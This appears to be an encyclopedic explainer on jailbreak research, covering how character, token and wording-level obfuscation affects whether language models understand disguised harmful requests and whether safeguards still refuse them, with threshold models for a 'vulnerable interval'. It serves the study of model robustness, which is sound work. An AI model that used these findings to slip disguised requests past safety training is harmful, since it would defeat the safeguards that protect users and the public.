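# Mathematical models of text obfuscation: when a language model still understands a disguised harmful request

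## Understanding a disguised request and recognising it as harmful

In research on AI safety, text obfuscation means any change to a request's characters, tokens or wording that makes its meaning harder to recover. People use it to try to get help that a language model would otherwise refuse. A light disguise tends to fail because the model still recognises the request as harmful and declines, while a very heavy one fails because the model can no longer read the request. There may be a range in between where the model understands the task but no safeguard reacts to it. Researchers use mathematical models of obfuscation to try to determine where that range begins and ends, and what shifts it.

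### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce more text. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes how most models do this by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A component called the tokenizer cuts every input into tokens before the model processes it. The usual method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common words end up whole and rare strings stay in fragments.

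Developers build a model in two main stages, pre-training and post-training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines its behaviour with selected examples and feedback. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Many developers also add filters, separate programs or models that screen inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past these safeguards.

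The standard score for jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that obtain harmful help. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is one of them, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt $t$, and $J$ is a judge that marks a response 1 for success and 0 otherwise. $K_i$ is the number of attempts at request $i$, up to a limit $K$. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeds, so the formula gives the fraction of requests with at least one successful attempt. This figure means little unless $K$ and $J$ are reported with it.

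The choice of judge alone can reverse a result. When Nguyen and colleagues put harmful requests to three open models in languages with little written text, the attack success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only checked whether stock refusal phrases were absent, but 2.7% under a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The team read all 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

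### Three levels of disguise

A character-level disguise replaces, removes or re-encodes letters. For example, the harmless question "What does a penguin eat in winter?" might become "Wh4t does a p3nguin e4t in w1nter?" Ciphers and homoglyphs (look-alike letters from other alphabets) are also used at this level. Changing the letters usually changes the tokens too, because the tokenizer's vocabulary comes from ordinary text. *Broken-Token* (2025) illustrates this with a line from Martin Luther King's best-known speech, in English and in a simple cipher, and proposes to catch disguised prompts by counting characters per token.

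Token-level obfuscation keeps the letters of a text the same and changes only how they are split into tokens. The Llama 3 tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). The split the tokenizer chooses is called the canonical tokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares it with splits drawn at random from all the valid ones and with the finest split, which has one token per character. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window cannot change the split, because the tokenizer always splits the same text the same way. Changing it requires access to the model's input after tokenization.

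Disguises at the level of meaning keep normal spelling and hide the request through indirect wording, as in "What does the flightless swimmer of the southern ice live on while the sun stays down?" Every word is common, but a reader has to infer the bird and the season. Translation into a language the model handles poorly also belongs at this level, as does translation into Toki Pona, a constructed language that makes so few distinctions that a reader has to guess much of the request.

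### Recovery and recognition

The outcome of a disguised request depends on two events, recovery and recognition. Recovery occurs when the model identifies the requested task. Recognition occurs when a safeguard, inside or outside the model, identifies the request as harmful. Either may fail to occur, and refusal does not require both.

| Outcome | Task recovered? | Harm recognised? | What the user receives |
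|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered and refused | Yes | Yes | A refusal that fits the request |
| Recovered and answered | Yes | No, or without effect | Harmful help |
| Not recovered | No | No | Confusion, nonsense or an answer to something else |
| Refused without understanding | No | No | A refusal prompted by the look of the text |

Only "recovered and answered" normally raises the ASR. If the ASR is the only reported metric, every other outcome in the table looks like safe behaviour.

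A model's failure to understand a request can prevent many of the harmful answers that people assume refusal prevents. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with requests for harmful instructions in several languages. The models refused 52% of the requests in English but only 12% in Yoruba. If refusal were the only obstacle, harmful answers should have been more common in Yoruba, but they fell from 27% to 12%. The study's comprehension score also fell, from 0.69 to 0.38. Across categories of harm, refusal and attack success were strongly negatively correlated in English (−0.84) and much more weakly in Yoruba (−0.41), as one would expect when many responses are neither refusals nor harmful help.

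A model can refuse a disguised request without understanding it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts in Unicode's mathematical bold alphabet. Mistral-7B, a small open model, could decode none of this text, yet it refused all 100 harmful prompts and all 100 harmless ones. A benchmark with only the harmful prompts would have given it a perfect score. The harm gap guards against this error by subtracting the refusal rate on matched harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones under the same disguise. The gap is large only when refusal depends on the content.

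Real responses do not always fit the four rows. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 105 harmful requests in a simple cipher to two Claude models and got back nothing they could analyse, neither a written refusal nor an answer, so they recorded the whole set as blocked. A response that translates the request is also hard to classify, because the model has read the text and may have named the task correctly, but has treated translation as the job. Their operative understanding rate (UR) therefore counts a response only if it identifies the task and treats it as the one to be answered, whether by helping or by refusing.

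The two events fit together in a simple product. If a model that has not recovered a task never gives harmful help with it, then

$$P(\text{harmful help}) = P(\text{recovered}) \times P(\text{answered} \mid \text{recovered}).$$

The condition holds closely but not perfectly. Among 6,300 scored responses, Jiang and colleagues found 17 that gave harmful help without counting as operative recovery. Suppose one model recovers 20% of disguised requests and answers half of those, while another recovers all of them and answers 10%. Both have an ASR of 10%. If the first model recovered more requests and still answered half of them, its ASR would rise towards 50%, but the second model's ASR could not rise this way because it already recovers every request. Counting only the requests that a model deciphered correctly isolates how often it answers requests it has understood. In *The Structural Safety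 Generalization Problem* (2025), success rates under two kinds of input cipher rose when the analysis was restricted in this way.

### Mismatched generalization

Later models start from the explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) of why a model can understand a disguised request and yet fail to refuse it. Pre-training uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Some inputs therefore fall within the model's abilities but outside its safety training. The model follows these inputs because what it learned about refusing does not carry over to them. *Jailbroken* calls this mismatched generalization and distinguishes it from a second failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. In the second case,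 the model may well have the information it needs to refuse, which is why the table allows for recognition "without effect".

They tested 32 harmful requests and labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic harmful answer or unclear. One disguise was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain characters. Given only the encoded text, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced unclear responses to all 32 requests. GPT-4, the more capable model, refused 26 and answered five, compared with one answered when the requests were in plain English. A harmless control question sent under the same disguises suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the encoding, so GPT-4's greater ability had made it vulnerable in a way the weaker model was not.

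When requests were disguised with ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 again answered five of the 32, but it refused only seven and gave unclear responses to 20. The ASR is the same as for Base64, but it does not show that Base64 failed mostly because GPT-4 refused the requests, while ROT13 failed mostly because GPT-4 did not understand them.

Wei and colleagues concluded from results like these that larger models and more data alone would not close the gap. They argued for "safety-capability parity", in which safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect. The gap changes as developers extend safety training. According to Bengio and colleagues, many leading models now resist most of the older jailbreak methods, although researchers keep finding new ones.

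Token-level changes perhaps test the ability half of the hypothesis most cleanly, because they change only how the text is split into tokens, not the text itself. Developers train models on canonical splits, yet Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance, averaged over 20 benchmarks, when they split its input at random, and 90.8% with one token per character. Its comprehension had generalised to inputs unlike anything in training, but refusal does not reliably generalise with it. Geh and colleagues showed that unusual splits of an unchanged harmful request can get past safety training in three models.

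There is also a logical reason to doubt that refusal will extend to disguised requests. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adapts an old philosophical puzzle about induction. Let E be a condition that holds throughout training and fails afterwards, and let "saferous" mean safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. A model trained on safe responses has seen the same examples as one trained on saferous responses, so the data cannot distinguish the two. E might be "the request is in readable English", and a disguise would then make E false. It follows that any forecast of how far refusal extends needs an assumption about how training generalises, in addition to the training examples. The argument does not show that models actually learn the saferous rule.

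Models sometimes refuse disguised requests more often than plain ones, contrary to a simple reading of the hypothesis, which implies that refusal fades as text moves away from ordinary writing. When Zhang and colleagues wrote requests in homoglyphs, inside a template that identified the text as encoded, Mistral-7B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% in plain text to 91%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 63%. The safety behaviour had spread too widely and become much less selective. These results are for small open models, and the template may account for part of them, but they show that disguise does not always reduce refusal.

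A deeper difficulty is that mismatched generalization implies a gap but does not specify where it lies. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they tested, so they had only indirect evidence of what safety training covered. Any disguise that works can be attributed to the gap afterwards. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea by proposing that techniques a model resists individually may together take a request beyond its safety training. This hypothesis is useful, but it still does not predict how far a request must be from what safety training covered before that training stops working.

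### What a mathematical model has to supply

The first quantity to define is therefore the obfuscation degree, which is the distance between the disguised text and the original under a stated measure. For token-level changes, Zheng and colleagues use a length ratio. If the canonical split of a sentence has 8 tokens and the altered one has 24, the ratio is 3. Anyone can compute this without running the model, which matters because if "heavily disguised" meant only "the model failed to read it", a prediction that heavy disguise defeats comprehension would be true by definition. It is doubtful that any single number can cover all disguises. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a harm gap of zero under homoglyphs and 0.18 under the bold mathematical alphabet, though it could decode both.

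Once the degree of disguise can be measured, a mathematical model should predict the share of each outcome at every degree, including refusals and failures to understand. The simplest version uses two cut-offs, which threshold models express as formulas. Above the recognition threshold, *a*, the safeguard no longer identifies the request as harmful. Above the recovery threshold, *b*, the language model no longer recovers the task. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the degrees between them form the vulnerable interval, and harmful answers should rise after *a* and fall after *b*. If *b* is smaller, the language model stops recovering the task before the safeguard fails, so there is no vulnerable interval.

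A rise and fall in harmful answers would be weak support on its own, because many different mathematical models can be fitted to that curve. A harder test is to estimate *b* from harmless requests alone, under the same disguise, and then predict the degree of disguise at which harmful answers to matched requests will stop. The prediction would be wrong if the language model kept giving usable harmful help well beyond the degree at which it could no longer follow harmless requests of similar difficulty.

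## How obfuscation is measured and how comprehension falls as it grows

To estimate the recovery threshold, researchers need a measure of how heavily a text is disguised and a curve relating that measure to how often the model still works out the task. Several measures are possible, and they can rank the same disguises in opposite orders.

### Counting changed characters and tokens

The simplest measure is the share of characters changed. "What does a penguin eat in winter?" has 34 characters, counting the spaces and the question mark. "Wh4t does a p3nguin e4t in w1nter?" differs in four characters, so its obfuscation degree is 4/34, or 0.12. When a disguise also adds or removes characters, the count becomes an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

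Some measures count only one kind of change. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) broke up words by inserting spaces. The word fragmentation rate is the share of gaps between neighbouring letters, across all words in a text, that receive a space. "Penguin" has six gaps, and "pen gu in" fills two of them, a rate of 0.33.

However, a small change to the characters can change the tokens a great deal. The length ratio that Zheng and colleagues use reflects extra tokens but not whether the original ones remain. Token-edit distance reflects both. It is the edit distance between the original and altered token sequences, divided by the number of tokens in the original. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example, the phrase "a young swan", which has 12 characters and three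 tokens. The table compares the paper's two altered versions with a third in which one word is missing.

| Altered version | Characters edited | Token-edit distance | Meaning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a youneg swan", split a / you / neg / swan | 1/12 = 0.08 | 2/3 = 0.67 | None |
| "a young swan", split a / y / oung / swan | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 | None |
| "a swan", split a / swan | 6/12 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | The swan's age |

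Dropping "young" is the largest of these changes when measured in characters but the smallest when measured in tokens, even though it is the only one that loses any meaning.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found the same reversal in a large body of ordinary text. Across five tokenizers, replacing a tenth of the characters at random gave a token-edit distance of 0.66 to 0.86, while dropping a tenth of the words gave only 0.09 to 0.11. When they corrupted characters in runs of twelve instead of one at a time, at the same overall rate, the distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36 because fewer words were damaged.

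### Embedding distance

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings receive similar vectors. Embedding distance compares the vector **u** of the original with the vector **v** of the disguised text:

$$O = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so *O* runs from 0 to 2. Suppose an embedding model produces (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the disguised text. Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96 and *O* is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026), a study of privacy, uses a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which would give the same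 pair a score of 0.02.

Another embedding model might produce (1, 0) and (1, 1) for the same two texts. The cosine would then be 0.71 and *O* would be 0.29, seven times as large. Real models also differ. *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) compared words with misspelled versions that kept some of the original tokens. In BERT, an early language model, the average cosine was 0.58, lower than the 0.69 between the correct words and the unrelated word "the". In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the cosine was 0.76 for the misspellings and 0.72 for "the". Many models place their vectors in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words look similar, and the range differs from model to model. Li and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw similarity scores across models.

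One remedy is to average the cosine across several embedding models. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026), which studies rewriting text to protect its author's privacy, uses the mean from three. This makes the score less dependent on any one model, but it does not help when none of them can decode the disguise. The vector of the disguised text is then close to arbitrary, and *O* reflects the embedding models' failure to understand the text, even though a chatbot might understand it easily.

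### Conditional entropy and Fano's inequality

Edit counts and embeddings measure how different two texts are. Conditional entropy measures whether the disguised text still determines the original. If *X* is the original and *Y* the disguised text, it is

$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(x \mid y),$$

the average number of bits of information still missing about the original for someone who has seen the disguised text. Suppose a person picks one of 16 animals, each equally likely, and asks "What does a ____ eat in winter?" with the name blanked out. Four bits are missing, since log₂ 16 = 4. If the first letter of the name stays visible and always narrows the choice to four animals, two bits are missing.

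Fano's inequality turns missing bits into a minimum error rate. Let *M* be the number of possible originals and *P*ₑ the probability that a guess at the original is wrong. Then

$$H(X \mid Y) \le h(P_e) + P_e \log_2(M-1),$$

where *h*(*P*ₑ) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right. This uncertainty is never more than one bit, which gives a simpler and slightly weaker version:

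$$P_e \ge \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

The error rate must be at least (4 − 1)/4, or 75%, for the blanked-out name and at least 25% for the name with a visible first letter. The best possible guesser would be wrong 94% of the time in the first example and 75% in the second, so the bound is correct but loose. It is useful because it holds for every reader, including future models.

Few of the disguises in this field lose enough information for the bound from Fano's inequality to matter. Replacing every letter of "a young swan" according to a fixed, known rule changes 10 of its 12 characters, but applying the rule backwards recovers the phrase exactly. The conditional entropy is therefore zero, and the bound puts no limit on comprehension. A translation into Toki Pona does lose information, because several originals can produce the same translation, and even a skilled reader can't tell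 from it which one was meant. For real requests, the conditional entropy is also hard to calculate, because it depends on how likely people are to send each possible request.

### Information that a model can use

A reversible encoding can keep all of the information and still be unreadable to a given model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, handle this by restricting the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors available to the reader, and let *f*[*y*](*x*) be the probability that predictor *f* gives to the true original *x* after seeing *y*. With ∅ standing for no text at all, usable information is

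$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid Y), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[y](x)\right].$$

The second expression is the average penalty of the best available predictor, where the penalty is larger when the predictor assigns less probability to the correct answer. If there are four equally likely tasks and no text, the best predictor assigns each task a probability of 1/4, for a penalty of 2 bits. If a plain request raises the probability the model assigns to the correct task to 1/2, the penalty drops to 1 bit, so the text contains 1 bit of usable information. If an encoded request leaves the probability at 1/4, it contains no usable information for the model, even though a reader with unlimited computing power could identify the task from either version.

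Under this definition, decoding a text creates usable information. This is impossible in standard information theory, where processing cannot add information about the original. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the idea to estimate how hard a dataset is for a given family of models. It also starts with the example of encrypted text, which is harder to understand but has the same information content in the standard sense.

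*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) proves an extreme version for an encoding that is easy to apply but hard to reverse. The encoding loses no information, because each string of *n* bits gets its own coded string. Yet under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient program can use the coded string to predict noticeably better than chance whether a randomly chosen set of the original's bits contains an odd number of ones. Disguised requests are far from this extreme, since a disguise is useless to its sender if the model cannot undo it.

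Usable information is the closest of these measures to comprehension, but it is a poor choice for the obfuscation degree. Computing it requires running the model, so using it to explain how disguise affects comprehension would be circular.

### The logistic recovery curve

Let *x* be the obfuscation degree and *R*(*x*) the share of requests at that degree whose task the model recovers. A common choice for a probability that falls from near 1 to near 0 is the logistic curve:

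$$R(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(k(x - b))}$$

Psychologists fit curves of this family to the chance that a person detects a faint light or reads a small letter. At *x* = *b* the exponential equals 1 and *R* is one half, so *b* changes from a sharp cut-off to the degree of obfuscation at which the model recovers half of the requests. The constant *k* sets the steepness. Each one-unit increase in *x* lowers the log-odds of recovery, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), by *k*, and recovery falls from 90% to 10% over 4.4/*k* units.

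| Obfuscation degree *x* | *R*(*x*) with *b* = 0.4, *k* = 10 | *R*(*x*) with *b* = 0.4, *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

"Threshold" is a reasonable description when *k* = 30, but when *k* = 10 the model fails on some requests well before *b* and still recovers some well after it.

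The logistic form assumes a plateau, a range of light disguise over which the model's comprehension barely falls. Tao and colleagues instead fitted an exponential decay, which has no plateau and falls fastest at the start. They tested nine sentence-embedding models and scored them by how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors matched human judgements of their similarity in meaning. The models kept 87–89% of their original score with a tenth of the words missing, but only 51–63% with a tenth of the characters replaced. When Tao and colleagues added a parameter that allowed for a plateau, the data supported a slight one for missing words and none for replaced characters.

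Recovery could still follow a logistic curve despite these results, because they measure the quality of a representation rather than success at a task. Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifted next-token probabilities in 18 text-generating models. Those probabilities can drift from the first typo while the model's answer stays the same, and then the answer can change quite suddenly.

### Inserted characters and the shape of the curve

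The best data for testing the logistic curve come from a study of cheating in online exams. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every character of an exam question, so that people would see a normal question but a chatbot would receive a corrupted copy. They tested this on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level maths word problems. The last column of the table shows the prediction for three inserted characters from a logistic curve drawn through the results for one and two.

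| Model | Accuracy, none inserted | One | Two | Three | Logistic prediction for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
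| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The prediction is within about three percentage points for the DeepSeek models but clearly too low for Qwen3-235B, which kept solving problems where the curve predicted failure. If other disguises have tails like this, a model will sometimes recover a request obfuscated far above *b*, and the logistic curve will not predict those cases.

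The midpoints differ widely between models. Accuracy falls below 50% at about 1.1 inserted characters for Qwen3-30B with reasoning on and at about 2.4 for DeepSeek-Chat, while DeepSeek-Reasoner stays above 50%. Recovery thresholds are therefore specific to each model, and *b* measured on one model is a poor predictor of *b* on another.

The fit also depends on the scale used to measure obfuscation. Inserting one, two or three characters per original character makes 50%, 67% or 75% of the text noise, and both scales are equally correct. On the percentage scale, the log-odds of a correct answer from Qwen3-30B with reasoning on fall about three times as fast between one and two inserted characters as between none and one. A curve that is close to logistic on the character scale is therefore not logistic on the percentage scale.

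Accuracy on maths problems measures recovery only indirectly. A model can understand a problem and still get the arithmetic wrong, which probably explains most of the errors on clean text. It can also fail because it couldn't recover one number, even when it could have said what the problem was about. Recognising a task is usually easier than completing it, so thresholds taken from maths scores are likely to be too low.

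### Typos, model size and alternative splits

Tsuji and colleagues tested ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on a task that needs little reasoning. They gave each model dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly without typos, so accuracy started at 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into 1 to 16 of the tokens that mattered most to the answer. Larger models stayed more accurate as the number of typos grew. With one typo, accuracy was 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. The typos fell on the most important tokens, so randomly placed typos would probably do less damage. The comparison between sizes is also inexact, because the models answered different sets of definitions.

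Other results do not support a rule that *b* always rises with model size. *LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell steadily as the typo rate rose, but it found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness. On a harder version of the exam, a model with 2 billion parameters scored slightly higher with typos than on clean text. Tao and colleagues measured how much replacing a tenth of the characters shifted the next-token probabilities of instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models. The shift was larger in models with 14 billion parameters or more than in those with 3 or 7 billion. Larger models may give better answers to corrupted text even though it disturbs their predictions more.

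Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, left the text uncorrupted and changed only how it was split into tokens. They gave OLMo-2 7B, an open model, programming and maths problems with randomly chosen splits. The model usually still understood the task, but it failed more often than with the standard split, and the gap was widest in programming. Failures under both kinds of split declined together during training, and dropped markedly when developers began fine-tuning the model on example answers. The ability to read unusual splits seems to grow with general competence, without any training aimed at it.

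Jain and colleagues also compared alternative splits with typos on the programming problems, and the typos hurt performance less. The alternative splits changed no characters, so any measure based on characters would score the more damaging change as no change at all. On some problems the model failed less often with an alternative split than with the standard one, so more disguise does not reduce comprehension of every request.

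In the other studies, the same amount of noise lowered accuracy by very different amounts. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied every kind of change at a nominal severity of 0.1. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K was 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with harmless filler added, 70.6% with slips to neighbouring keys and 56.9% with swapped letters. Zhuo and colleagues kept the noise rate at one inserted character per original character and put irrelevant background text, corrupted in the same way, before each problem. The longest background lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B with reasoning enabled from 57.5% to 22.3%, though the same background without noise made no difference. When they instead told the model that the text contained meaningless characters and asked it to ignore them, accuracy rose to 72.8%. The threshold depends on the kind of change, the length of the text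 and the instructions around it, so an estimate of *b* is only useful for requests that match in all of these.

### When comprehension falls and then recovers

Tong and colleagues found an exception to the assumption, shared by every version of the recovery curve so far, that more disguise means less comprehension on average. They inserted spaces inside words at eleven fragmentation rates, from 0 (normal text) to 1 (a space between every pair of characters). Models received two versions of a long document, one with some lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were legal contracts, code changes and collections of maths problems, 100 of each. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and reports few wrong ones.

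Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku all scored worst at intermediate rates and then partly recovered as the text approached complete fragmentation. On the code changes, scores rose slightly before they fell, perhaps because a few spaces break long programming names into more readable pieces. Among the other models, Grok-4.1-Fast's scores mostly just fell, Qwen3-Plus's curves were irregular, and DeepSeek-V3 scored badly throughout.

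Tong and colleagues propose a two-regime hypothesis, in which models process text either as whole words or as characters. In nearly normal text, most words keep their usual tokens, so the model works with whole words. In completely fragmented text, every token is a single character, and the model can work from characters. At intermediate rates, some words are intact and others are in irregular pieces, and neither method works well.

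*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how three open models handle text split into single characters. The models rebuild many of the original words in their internal activations. When the team removed these rebuilt words in the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply, so the models were relying on them. The models therefore seem to read such text by rebuilding words from letters and then proceeding as usual. Some models do this much better than others. On four question-answering tests, single-character tokens lowered accuracy by between 3.5 and 7.8 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, but by between 31 and 36 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. This difference might partly explain why only some models recover at high fragmentation.

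The other evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Giving Gemini 3.0 Flash three worked examples with fragmented text did not remove the dip, which suggests that the model was not simply confused about the task. Extra spaces between words, rather than inside them, had almost no effect. Tong and colleagues also inserted a space only after the first character of each word, and the dip largely disappeared on contracts and maths. They conclude that the irregularity of the fragments matters more than their number. But this method also inserts far fewer spaces, so the test cannot separate the effect of regularity from that of amount. In "What does a penguin eat in winter?", this method could fill at most six of the 21 gaps, a fragmentation rate of 0.29, so it never reaches the heavy fragmentation at which scores had recovered.

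The dip also depends on the task. Listing missing lines requires an exact comparison of two long texts, which is a stricter test than understanding a request. When Tong and colleagues gave models single maths problems, only Gemini 3.0 Flash showed the dip, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their best scores at every rate. The dip may therefore be small or absent when capable models read short requests.

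Where it does occur, the definition of *b* fails, because there is no degree above which the model stops recovering the task. The two-regime hypothesis suggests a replacement with one curve for each way of reading:

$$R(x) = \max\{W(x),\, C(x)\}$$

Here *W* is the chance that the model recovers the request from whole words, which falls as *x* grows, and *C* is the chance that it recovers the request from characters, which rises. If *W* falls to one half at *x* = 0.35 and *C* reaches one half at *x* = 0.75, the model recovers most requests below 0.35 and above 0.75 but few in between. The vulnerable interval could then have two separate parts. A researcher who stopped testing at 0.6 would see a good fit to a logistic curve with *b* = 0.35 and wrongly predict that the model can't read heavier disguises.

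A better measure of disguise might restore a single falling curve. Tong and colleagues tried token entropy, which is high when a document contains a wide and even mix of tokens. As fragmentation grows, token entropy rises and then falls, while the scores do roughly the opposite. But entropy peaks at a lower fragmentation rate than the one where the models score worst, so two versions of a document can have the same token entropy and quite different scores. Until someone finds a measure without this problem, a recovery threshold is safe to use only for a disguise that researchers have tested from its lightest version to its heaviest.

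## Threshold models of when a disguised request is understood

The recovery curve describes when a language model can still read a disguised request. Predicting harmful answers also requires modelling when a safeguard stops recognising the request as harmful. One published model uses a single obfuscation threshold for both events, and another uses separate thresholds. This choice determines whether a vulnerable interval can exist for a simple request.

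### One obfuscation threshold

Shang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Deeply Detect Complex Malicious Queries?*, give every text *t* two scores. Ob(*t*) is its obfuscation, and tox(*t*) is its toxicity, meaning how harmful its content is. Each score has a threshold, τ for obfuscation and θ for toxicity. For a request *Q* with parts *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, their response function is, in plainer notation,

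$$\text{Response}(Q) = \begin{cases} \text{refusal} & \text{if } Ob(Q) < \tau \text{ and } tox(Q) > \theta \\ \text{answer} & \text{if } Ob(Q) < \tau \text{ and } tox(Q) < \theta \\ \text{the responses to } s_1, \dots, s_n, \text{ joined} & \text{if } Ob(Q) > \tau \end{cases}$$

The first two lines describe a readable request, which the language model refuses if it is harmful and answers if it is not. The third line describes a request above τ. Here the language model tries to check the whole request for toxicity and fails. It then responds to each part separately, following a second function:

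$$\text{Response}(s_i) = \begin{cases} \text{answer} & \text{if } Ob(s_i) < \tau \\ \text{nonsense} & \text{if } Ob(s_i) > \tau \end{cases}$$

Toxicity does not appear in the second function, so a readable part gets an answer whether or not it is harmful.

If a harmful request cannot be divided, its only part is the request itself. Below τ, the language model refuses. Above τ, the first function passes the request to the second, which returns nonsense because the obfuscation is above τ. No degree of obfuscation therefore produces a harmful answer. In effect, τ is both the recognition threshold *a* and the recovery threshold *b*, so the vulnerable interval has no width.

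Shang and colleagues describe this case and say that it matches common experience with language models. It does not match all the evidence, because GPT-4 gave harmful answers to some requests that Wei and colleagues sent in Base64 alone. The mathematical model is consistent with those answers only if GPT-4 somehow divided each request first.

### The assumption that language models split requests

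For requests with several parts, harmful help becomes possible when the obfuscation of the whole request is above τ and that of its harmful part is below τ. The table uses an arbitrary threshold of τ = 20 and assumes that every request is toxic as a whole. It also assumes that obfuscation adds up across parts, as Shang and colleagues claim.

| Ob of whole request | Ob of harmful part | Ob of harmless part | Predicted response |
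|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | No such part | Refusal |
| 30 | 30 | No such part | Nonsense |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Refusal |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | Harmful help and some nonsense |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | Harmful help and a harmless answer |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | Nonsense and a harmless answer |

Shang and colleagues also claim that a language model will answer a harmful part whose own obfuscation exceeds τ, but their response function contradicts this, as the last row shows. The function can explain why a model answers a readable harmful sentence in confusing surroundings, but not why it answers a heavily disguised one.

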